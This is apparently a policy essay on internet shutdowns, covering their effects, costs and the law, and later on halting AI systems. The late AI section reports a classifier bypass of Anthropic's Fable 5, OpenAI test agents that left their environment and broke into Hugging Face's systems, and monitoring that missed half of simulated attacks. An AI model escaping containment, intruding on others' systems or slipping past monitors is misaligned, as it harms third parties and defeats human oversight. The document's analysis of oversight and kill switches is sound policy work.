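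Exam fraud is also a real problem. In 2016 more than half a million Algerian students had to retake parts of their final school exams after the questions leaked on social media. A shutdown during the exam can slow the spread of a leaked paper but cannot stop someone from leaking it the night before. Collecting phones at the door would cost far less than a shutdown. Sudan cut mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period in July 2025, during a civil war, when many people depended on their phones for news of the fighting and for help. Governments have published little evidence that exam shutdowns reduced cheating.

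### Do shutdowns prevent violence?

Simply comparing days with and without shutdowns can make shutdowns look more or less effective than they are. Suppose a district official in India expects a riot tomorrow and cuts mobile data tonight. If the riot takes place, a researcher will see violence after a shutdown, even if the shutdown made the riot smaller. If no riot was coming, the researcher will see calm after a shutdown that achieved nothing.

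The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in 2014 that Egypt's shutdown of 28 January 2011 helped the protests spread, because people who could not follow events online went out to find news and gathered in more places. This fits what happened in Cairo, but the protests might have spread anyway. Activists had already called for large demonstrations on that day, which was why the government cut communications when it did.

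#### Protest in India

Jan Rydzak, then a researcher at Stanford University, tried to reduce this problem by looking at how protests developed over several days. In a 2019 paper, he used daily protest records from India's 36 states and territories in 2016 to compare protests during shutdowns with protests where the internet stayed on.

Rydzak found that each successive day of protest during a shutdown brought more violence than was usual with the internet on. The results for peaceful protest were inconsistent, and none of his comparisons showed that shutdowns consistently reduced protest over several days. He suggested that a peaceful march depends on organisers who can tell people where to go and how to behave, while a riot needs much less coordination.

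His comparison improves on a simple count of violent days, but officials may still shut down the internet precisely where they expect a protest to escalate. The data also covers whole states, while most Indian shutdowns cover a district or less, so the violence may have occurred somewhere that still had service. His results are good evidence that shutdowns do not reliably calm a protest, but weaker evidence that they make it violent.

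#### State violence in Syria

In a 2015 paper, the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by Syrian government forces from March 2011 to September 2013 with the dates of nationwide internet outages. Killings increased significantly during the outages, especially where the army was fighting armed opposition groups.

The outages might have affected the records as well as the killings, because witnesses who are offline cannot easily report a death. Gohdes therefore estimated how many killings had gone unrecorded by comparing lists of deaths from several organisations. The fewer names independent lists share, the more deaths are probably missing from all of them. She found no sign that unrecorded killings were more common during outages, and concluded that the government was using the outages to weaken its opponents during military operations rather than to hide atrocities.

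Her finding complicates the common criticism that authorities use shutdowns to conceal grave human-rights abuses. Rosson and Anthonio make this argument and count 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with such abuses. They include a case only if there is evidence of serious violence in the same place and period as the shutdown, so their count measures how often the two occur together but does not explain why. Concealment may still be the aim in other countries, and Syria had few nationwide outages in the period Gohdes studied.

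In a second paper, published in 2020, Gohdes classified more than 60,000 records of killings by the Syrian government by whether the victims had been individually targeted. Targeted killings were more common where internet access was better, and indiscriminate violence was more common where access was poor. A violent government can also benefit from keeping the internet on, because it can use the network to find its opponents.

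#### What the newer studies add

The two 2026 studies of Iran are useful here mainly because they show how easily a researcher could get the dates and places of its shutdowns wrong. They do not test whether the shutdowns reduced unrest. Aceto and colleagues describe local disruptions from 29 December 2025, concentrated in commercial, administrative and protest-prone areas, before the national shutdown on 8 January. A researcher who treated the first week of January as a normal period would be comparing the national shutdown with these local disruptions.

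Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80% to 88% of Iran's blocks of internet addresses remained announced to the world during the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns, so a dataset that relied on withdrawn routes would largely miss these shutdowns. Counts of visible devices can also be inaccurate. After each restoration in 2026, the count rose to about 3.6 times its original level, mostly because gateway equipment was sending false replies from addresses with no device behind them.

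While the internet was shut down during the January protests, Iranian security forces killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands. That violence could have ended the protests even if the internet had stayed on, so the end of the protests does not show that the shutdown worked either.

### What shutdowns cost

Most estimates of a shutdown's cost start from the size of the economy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that Egypt's shutdown cost $18 million a day, or $90 million over five days, based on the blocked services' share of output, about 3% to 4% (Associated Press, *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says*, 2011). The OECD treated this as a minimum. It left out losses to other businesses that needed the internet, including online shops, tourism and call centres (CIPESA, *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet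 and mobile phone services*, 2011).

The Brookings Institution (2016), an American think tank, extended the method to many countries, accounting for how long each shutdown lasted and how much of the economy depended on the internet. It estimated that 81 shutdowns between July 2015 and June 2016 cost more than $2.4 billion, according to the Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

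Such calculations tend to treat all activity during a shutdown as lost, but some of it is only delayed. A customer who cannot order shoes on Tuesday may order them on Thursday. The estimates are therefore probably too high for shutdowns of a few hours, though Deloitte points out that even short disruptions can destroy time-sensitive deals. For shutdowns of several months, the estimates may be too low, because firms close and customers do not come back.

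Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the shutdown caused direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day, and up to $80 million with indirect effects. Over 86 days, that would be roughly $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion in direct losses, and up to about $6.9 billion in total. Reuters could not verify his figures. Losses from the shutdown are also difficult to separate from those caused by the war, which damaged factories and transport links at the same time.

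The effect on data prices is easier to attribute to the shutdown. The Associated Press reported that people in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 for one gigabyte during the shutdown. Afterwards, 30 gigabytes cost about $2.25, or about one-hundredth as much per gigabyte.

None of these estimates includes deaths. Ramadan documents two from January 2011 in which the loss of communications played a part. One victim was a young mother who had a stroke in Cairo. The hospital could not use the scanner it needed because the employee with the key had gone home and nobody could phone him. The other was an 18-year-old with a gunshot wound, whose friends could not call an ambulance and took an hour and a half to get him to a hospital. Both might have died anyway, and the woman's sister also blamed the doctors for neglect. Ramadan believes there were other victims but had no way to find them.

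## When a communications shutdown is lawful

The ITU Constitution lets a government suspend its international service without giving a reason, but human-rights law requires it to justify the suspension to the people it cuts off. Most shutdowns probably don't meet that requirement. However, courts have often ruled only after service returned, and some governments that lost in court have shut down communications again.

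### The three-part test

The main global rule is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. It protects everyone's freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", so it covers messages across borders. A government may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

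Lawyers usually divide these conditions into legality, necessity and proportionality. OHCHR's *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the UN human rights office, applies them to shutdowns:

- Legality requires a published law, precise enough for people to know when a shutdown can happen. A law that only mentions national security or public order is probably too vague.
- Necessity requires that the shutdown serve one of the aims in Article 19, and that no less intrusive measure would achieve it.
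- Proportionality requires that the harm not exceed what the aim justifies. This includes harm to people who have nothing to do with the threat.

The government has to prove that it meets all three conditions.

Suppose police expect a riot in a provincial capital, and the governor cuts mobile data across the province for a month. The cut may meet the legality requirement if a statute gives him this power and describes such emergencies. Preventing a riot is a legitimate aim. But he also needs evidence that the cut will reduce violence, and research on shutdowns has produced little. He would also have to explain why extra police would not be enough. Even if he could, a month without mobile data in villages far from the capital would almost certainly be disproportionate.

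A one-night shutdown in part of a city would be easier to defend than a longer or wider one, but still difficult. OHCHR considers that blanket shutdowns can never be justified. It accepts that a government might lawfully block a particular communications service, but only as a last resort in the most exceptional circumstances.

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state set aside some of its duties under Article 19 during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The state must then tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has set aside and why.

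The Covenant does not bind every government. Myanmar, which had the most shutdowns in 2025, has not joined it, and China has signed but not ratified it. India, Iran and Russia are parties.

### Do the two treaties conflict?

According to *Internet shutdowns*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Iran cited the ITU's halting clauses to justify its 2026 blackout. Specialists disagree about how much support those clauses give.

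In a 2021 report on peaceful assembly, UN Special Rapporteur Clément Voule argued that reading Articles 34 and 35 of the ITU Constitution as authority for shutdowns contradicts human-rights law. He asked the ITU to issue guidance that the articles never authorise a shutdown. OHCHR more cautiously treated them as valid but subject to states' human-rights duties, and suggested that ITU members consider revising them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the view that Egypt was within its rights under telecommunication law when it suspended services in 2011, although it had not notified other states.

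OHCHR's reading is the most convincing. Article 35 permits a state to suspend service but does not require it to, so the state can comply with both treaties by leaving the service on. Article 35 also releases the state only from its promise to other ITU members to carry their traffic, not from its obligations to people under another treaty. Egypt could therefore have been entitled to suspend its service under telecommunication law and still have violated the Covenant.

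The 2012 version of the International Telecommunication Regulations gives this reading some support. In its preamble, as published by ITU, member states commit to applying the Regulations in a way that respects their human-rights obligations. But this commitment applies to the Regulations, not the Constitution, and many states never accepted the 2012 text. Hogan Lovells says there is still no clear guidance on how to read the two articles alongside human-rights law.

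#### People in a neighbouring country

The Covenant's protection of people abroad is less certain. *Scenario 24*, a legal exercise published by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), describes a government that cuts its country's international connections during protests. A neighbouring state that depends on those connections also loses most of its internet access.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state owes human-rights duties abroad only where it physically controls the territory or the person. A minority thought it was enough for the state to control whether the person can exercise the right in question. The scenario uses the minority view. Under the majority view, people in the Central African Republic who lost service when Cameroon cut its own in 2025 would have had no human-rights claim against Cameroon.

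Their government might have had a claim of its own, because the same experts considered that cutting off another state's internet access violates its sovereignty to the extent that doing so interferes with inherently governmental functions, such as law enforcement.

### UN standards since 2022

OHCHR advised states not to shut down the internet at all. Those that do so anyway must meet the three-part test and keep the shutdown as narrow as possible in time, area and services. OHCHR also asked for three procedural safeguards:

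1. A court or another independent body must authorise the shutdown beforehand.
2. The government must announce it in advance to the public and to service providers, with its legal basis, scope and duration.
3. People affected must have access to redress, including a ruling that the shutdown was unlawful even after it has ended.

A right to a ruling after the event would have helped the American cable companies in 1919. Prior authorisation is the hardest safeguard to provide in a sudden attack, when there may be no time to find a judge.

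These requirements are recommendations, and later UN resolutions have repeatedly condemned shutdowns without adding a means of enforcement. Access Now listed many of these resolutions in a brief to Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court in February 2026. In December 2023 the General Assembly listed shutdowns among the restrictions that states should avoid. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed themselves to "refrain from Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". On 6 July 2026 the Human Rights Council unanimously adopted a resolution condemning shutdowns, platform blocking and the slowing of services, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

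Governments can support UN Human Rights Council texts against shutdowns and still defend their own. In 2021 the Council called on states to stop disrupting access "in violation of international human rights law", so a government can argue that its own disruption did not violate that law. The June 2026 draft of the Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026) condemns shutdowns without that qualification, but only in its preamble. The numbered paragraphs, which contain the requests to states, do not mention shutdowns, though one calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human-rights law.

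### Kashmir and the Indian Supreme Court

On 4 August 2019 the Indian authorities cut mobile, landline and internet services in the Kashmir valley. The next day the government ended the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, told the Supreme Court that she could not publish the paper's Srinagar edition. Malik (2022) recounts that the petitioners also complained that the authorities had neither supplied the suspension orders nor justified the restrictions. The government argued that it was preventing terrorism and violence.

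A three-judge bench of the Supreme Court of India held in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (10 January 2020) that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet, so any suspension of internet service must be proportionate. The judges did not decide whether internet access is itself a fundamental right, because nobody had argued the point.

The judges ordered the authorities to publish all suspension orders, present and future, so that people could challenge them. They ruled out indefinite suspensions and required a review every seven days. They also told officials to reconsider the existing orders immediately and to consider allowing essential services such as hospitals and online banking.

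But the court did not restore the internet or strike down any of the orders. Later that month the authorities allowed slow 2G mobile data for approved websites. In May 2020, when a journalists' foundation asked for 4G, the court referred the request to a committee chaired by the Union home secretary. 4G did not return to the whole territory until February 2021, 18 months after the cut.

Not all states have complied with the order to publish. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, reported in 2023 that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet in the previous three years had not published their orders. The Supreme Court clarified in 2024 that the outcome of each review must be public too.

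### The ECOWAS Court

The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) hears human-rights complaints against ECOWAS member states. Its first ruling on a shutdown concerned Togo, where the opposition planned protests over presidential term limits for 6 to 8 September 2017. The government cut internet access, and seven organisations and a blogger sued. They said the government had ordered two operators, Togocel and Moov, to keep diplomatic and government services connected.

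In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), a case before the ECOWAS Court of Justice, Togo did not deny the internet shutdown. It argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that the country risked civil war. The court accepted that national security can justify limits on some rights. But it held that access to the internet deserves legal protection because people need it to exercise free expression, so a government must have a law that sets out the grounds for interfering with it. Togo lost because it had not identified such a law.

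The court awarded each applicant 2 million CFA francs, roughly $3,400 at the time. It ordered Togo to prevent a recurrence and to pass laws that met its human-rights obligations. It refused to condemn a draft law that the applicants said would have let the government shut down the internet at will.

Because Togo had shown no legal basis for the shutdown, the judges never had to decide whether three days without internet were necessary or proportionate. The judgment is therefore a strong precedent against shutdowns that no law authorizes, but it offers little help in challenging one carried out under a bad law. It also did not stop Togo from restricting the internet again in 2025.

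The court's later cases show a similar gap between ruling and result:

- Nigeria banned Twitter in June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president. Within weeks the court ordered the authorities not to prosecute people for using it. This gave users some protection while the ban was in force, but the court did not declare the ban unlawful until July 2022, six months after it had ended.
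- Guinea lost a case in October 2023 over shutdowns in 2020. Weeks later its military government restricted social media for about three months.
- Senegal lost in 2025 over shutdowns in 2023. The court found that they had also violated the right to work of one applicant, an IT professional, according to The Gambia Journal's *ECOWAS Court rules Senegal's 2023 internet shutdowns violated human rights*. The president whose government ordered those cuts had left office a year earlier.

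### Rulings that restored service

A few national courts have ruled on shutdowns while people were still offline. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ordered operators to restore the internet because the minister who shut it down had no authority under the statute he used. Service returned the same day. The judge did not need to assess the government's security claims, which may be why he could rule so quickly. But he left open whether the right official could have given the same order.

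In Sudan, a lawyer sued the mobile operator Zain during a shutdown in June 2019 and won. Because he had sued only on his own behalf, the company restored only his connection. Other customers had to wait for a broader order in July. After the coup of October 2021, a Khartoum court ordered operators on 9 November to restore service, but service did not return until 18 November.

OHCHR notes that higher courts in Pakistan and Indonesia overturned rulings against shutdowns. The European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on a full shutdown by 2024, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Factsheet Internet Shutdowns* (2024), but it has ruled against overly broad blocking. In a 2012 case, Turkey had blocked all of Google Sites to reach one illegal page, which also cut off an academic's unrelated website. The court found that this violated his freedom of expression.

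### Rules written in advance

India and the United States have both written rules in advance for halting communications in a crisis. The table compares India's two sets of rules with three American texts: section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a 2010 bill that Congress did not pass, and SOP 303, a protocol for cutting mobile service.

| Rule | Who decides | Who checks the decision | Time limit |
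|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2017 | Union or state home secretary, or a joint secretary if unavoidable | A committee of senior officials, within five working days | 15 days per order, added in 2020 |
| India, 2024 | Union or state home secretary | A similar committee, within five days | 15 days per order |
| Section 706, for wire networks | The President, after proclaiming a state or threat of war | Nobody named, but owners can sue for compensation | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress resolves |
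| US bill, 2010, as amended in committee | The President, after declaring a cyber emergency | Congress, for any extension beyond 120 days | 30 days, renewable |
| SOP 303 | State homeland security advisers or federal homeland security officials | Federal staff verify the request | None known |

#### India's suspension rules

In August 2017, India's Department of Telecommunications issued the country's first dedicated shutdown rules, the *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017), under a telegraph law of 1885. Until then, local magistrates had often ordered shutdowns under a general power to prevent disorder. The rules reserved the decision for home secretaries. In an emergency, a joint secretary could sign the order, but it lapsed unless the home secretary confirmed it within 24 hours.

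India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* replaced the country's earlier suspension rules. Orders must now be published with reasons, the area affected and the duration, according to Drishti IAS, a company that prepares candidates for India's civil-service exams. The government thus wrote part of the *Anuradha Bhasin* judgment into the rules but did not add an independent reviewer.

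Under the 2024 draft rules, the national review committee consists of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications, according to Business Standard's *DoT's new Telecom Act rules explained*. All three work for the government that gave the order. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the central government did not keep records of the shutdowns that states had ordered, so it could not have known how often reviewers disagreed with them.

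The time limit is also weak, because officials can issue a new order when the old one expires. In Manipur, a north-eastern state with severe ethnic violence, the authorities used a series of short orders to keep mobile internet off for most of May to December 2023. Britain's weekly telegraph warrants of 1863 could be renewed in the same way.

The requirement for a written order from a named official has been more useful. In March 2022 West Bengal cut the internet in several districts for a few hours a day during school exams. The Calcutta High Court stayed the order within a week, partly because the official who issued it did not appear to have that power and the order contained no finding of a public emergency. Some exams had already taken place, but the ruling ended the shutdowns for the rest. As in Zimbabwe, judges could check who had issued the order and on what grounds without having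 to reassess secret intelligence.

#### Section 706 and the "kill switch" bills

Section 706 lets the American President close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency. His power over wire networks, which Congress added in 1942, requires a state or threat of war. Once the relevant condition is met, he need only deem the measure necessary. The 1918 resolution left much the same judgment to the President, and Judge Hand considered that judgment unreviewable.

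The wording about wires is probably broad enough to cover the internet's cables and exchanges, although no court has decided this. Mobile networks use radio, so the President could arguably close them under the easier test. The section entitles owners to compensation if the government takes over their networks, but it does not mention users.

On paper, Congress can end control of wire networks early by a resolution that both houses pass without the President's signature, but this safeguard may no longer work. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar mechanism because Congress cannot change legal rights without presenting the measure to the President.

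In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a bill that would have let the President order emergency measures for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, in a cyber emergency. The measures had to be the least disruptive feasible. Critics called the bill an internet kill switch. Lieberman encouraged that description when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that the United States needed the same ability.

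The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President far broader power, and that their bill would make him less likely to use it. The bill's text gave their argument some support, since it included time limits and a duty to minimise disruption, which section 706 lacks for radio and largely lacks for wires. But section 706 would have stayed in force, so a President who disliked the bill's limits could still have tried to use it.

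The senators introduced a revised bill in February 2011, weeks after Egypt's shutdown. It stated that no federal official had authority to shut down the internet, and it would have let companies challenge in court a decision to list them as critical infrastructure. Congress passed neither version.

#### SOP 303

SOP 303 dates from 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities cut mobile service in New York's road tunnels, fearing that someone might detonate a bomb by phone. They did so without proper coordination, and a federal advisory committee recommended a common procedure. Its published summary describes four steps:

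1. A state's homeland security adviser, or a federal homeland security official, decides that a shutdown is needed and requests it. It may cover a single tunnel or a whole metropolitan area.
2. A federal coordination centre verifies the request and asks a series of questions to establish whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre notifies the mobile companies in the affected area.
4. When the need has passed, the centre goes through a similar process to restore service.

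Verification protects against hoaxes and hasty requests, and few shutdown rules anywhere include a procedure for restoring service. But the government has kept most of the document secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for the full text, including the questions. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the government could withhold material if releasing it might endanger someone's life, for example by helping a bomber defeat the protocol.

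It is reasonable to keep the exact questions secret, because a bomber could use them to fake a request to restore service. Secrecy is harder to justify for the legal basis, the maximum duration or the number of times officials have used the protocol. A procedure that the public cannot read also does little to meet the requirement of legality.

The most controversial American shutdown happened outside SOP 303. On 11 August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, expected a protest over a police shooting and switched off the equipment that provided mobile service in several of its underground stations for about three hours. BART controlled the equipment, so it did not need a mobile company to cooperate, and no federal official had to verify anything.

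A 2013 California law generally requires a judge's order before a public body may interrupt communications. The judge must find that there is probable cause to believe someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, that there would be serious danger without immediate action, and that the interruption is narrowly tailored. If there is immediate danger of death or serious injury and no time to reach a judge, officials may act first but must normally apply to a court within six hours. This exception largely solves the problem with OHCHR's demand for prior authorisation, because it allows an emergency halt without leaving officials to review their own decision. However, the law binds only public bodies in California, and a President acting under section 706 would not need a judge's order.

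## What is halted when an AI system is halted

An order to halt "an AI system" could mean closing one customer's account, withdrawing a model from everyone or shutting down a data centre. Each of these affects different people and needs a different company's cooperation. An order to cut mobile service in a railway station is more definite, because the judge who approves it knows roughly what will stop working.

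*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone can intervene. They range from the chips and buildings that a system needs to the software and network links through which it acts. Each level has "intervention owners", who control the switch there and may have had no part in developing the model. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire site.

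### Six possible objects

The table applies this approach to six things a government might want to halt.

| Object of the halt | Who holds the switch | What else stops | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's access | The company that provides the model to that user | The user's own work | Yes |
| A hosted model | The developer, plus any cloud provider that runs a copy | Every product and task that relies on the model | Yes, as long as someone keeps the file |
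| A running agent | The business that deployed it, or whoever controls its credentials and computers | The task in progress | The agent can start again, but the effects of its past actions remain |
| A data centre | The site's operator | The work of all other customers at the site | Usually |
| A training run | The developer or the owner of the computers | Little outside the developer | Yes, from the last saved state |
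| Downloaded copies | Each person who holds one | Whatever that person uses it for | A deleted copy is easy to replace if another survives |

The narrowest halts do the least damage, but people can often get around them. A banned user may simply open another account.

Agents are harder to halt cleanly because they may be in the middle of a task. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets a business halt a single request, a session, an agent or its whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The product blocks the credentials the agent needs. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* explains that such a switch operates outside the model's reasoning, so the agent cannot override it, but that it can also interrupt legitimate work. If an agent is moving a hospital's records between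 two databases and loses access halfway, some records may be in neither.

Perez gives a railway example of a halt that left a system in a dangerous state. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes on. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, but the locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. The pressure leaked, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. An order to halt an agent that controls machinery would likewise have to specify what state to leave the machinery in.

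A halt also depends on someone noticing the problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which stopped them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI has since changed its procedure, according to Axios. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This makes a halt the default, but only for behaviour that the monitor catches. Anthropic, another American developer, tested its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight of them every time.

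Closing a data centre to halt an AI system also stops everything other customers run there. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more selective method, in which AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Existing versions of this technology would need better protection against tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also have to make sure all the most advanced ones had the licensing mechanism.

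Halting a training run disrupts the fewest people, since nobody outside the developer uses the model yet. For the same reason, outsiders may not know the run is happening. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists monitoring among the things a government would need, along with limits on the computing power used for training and criteria for which data centres to watch.

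Downloaded copies of a model are the hardest to halt. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built from customers' face data without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez notes that outsiders cannot readily confirm such a deletion, because a model's file is quick to copy and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. Everalbum was a single known company, and deletion is harder to enforce when thousands of people may hold copies of a downloaded model.

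### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic, targeting two hosted models that the American developer could switch off itself.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

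On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

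A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could access either model, whether abroad or in the United States. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The letter did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

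#### The dispute over the danger

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic replied the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the bypass as essentially a request to read particular code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should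 be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including several older ones, could do the same, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic has the better argument about this bypass. But officials may have feared that similar methods would draw more dangerous help out of Fable 5, and tests of one reported technique cannot rule that out.

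The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and another that covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide licence requirement for all foreigners before. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

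The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this reading "a considerable stretch", because a user sees only the model's answers, not the model itself. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory could train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay replies that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

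#### The return

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

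Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, so users got back a slightly less useful product. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

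### The directive and the five questions

The trigger was an official judgement of risk, with no published threshold. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The industry also had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The June bypass would apparently have scored low on the first of these, though Anthropic has an interest in that result.

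Lutnick made the decision for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve a letter of this kind. Kessler said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic decided to cut off Americans as well, although the order left it little choice.

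Commerce notified one company in a confidential letter, and the press published the text four days later. Users lost access to the tool without warning or a transition period. The order was meant to keep the tool from attackers, but CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that it ended up hurting people who defend networks against attack. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

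No independent body reviewed the order before it took effect. House members wrote to Lutnick on 18 June about this new use of export controls, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The controls ended a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot, a problem the American cable companies also faced in 1919.

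Users had no date or published condition for the models' return. Perez compares this kind of halt with the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators lifted that order only after a public directive had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. Anthropic's models also returned after a specific repair, which government researchers tested. But the company and the government worked out privately what would be sufficient, and Anthropic described the repair only on the day the controls ended.

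### What stopped harmful AI systems in the past

In June 2026 a company could switch off its models within hours, and the main doubt was whether the government had the authority to make it do so. Perez's study of earlier incidents suggests that legal authority is often what is missing.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, which contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his classification rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements under a procedure he had registered beforehand, and decided the hard cases himself.

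Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. Of the remaining 1,213, he found no stop in 972, or about 80%. Companies and other private institutions stopped 76 systems by their own decision, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped only 32.

The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. In 2016, a security robot hit a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Many harms are over before anyone could intervene, and a stop that prevents harm may never be recorded in the database.

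In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but did not. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. One of his examples of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used in bail and sentencing decisions for years. Researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

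The pattern reverses for agents and for physical harm. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 gaps involving agents, and in 51 of the 64 involving physical harm. But Perez counts driverless cars and robots as agents, and only six of those 30 gaps involved software agents. His study therefore provides little evidence about the systems that most worry supporters of AI kill switches.

Using language models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they would often have agreed by chance because in most incidents no system was stopped. They agreed on feasibility in only about 60%. They could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

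The division between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result, since Perez has no measure of how often the models agreed on it. The result also depends on his decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he recorded in his coding rules that platforms cannot reliably screen out such material in advance. Classifying them as technical gaps would make the legal majority considerably smaller.

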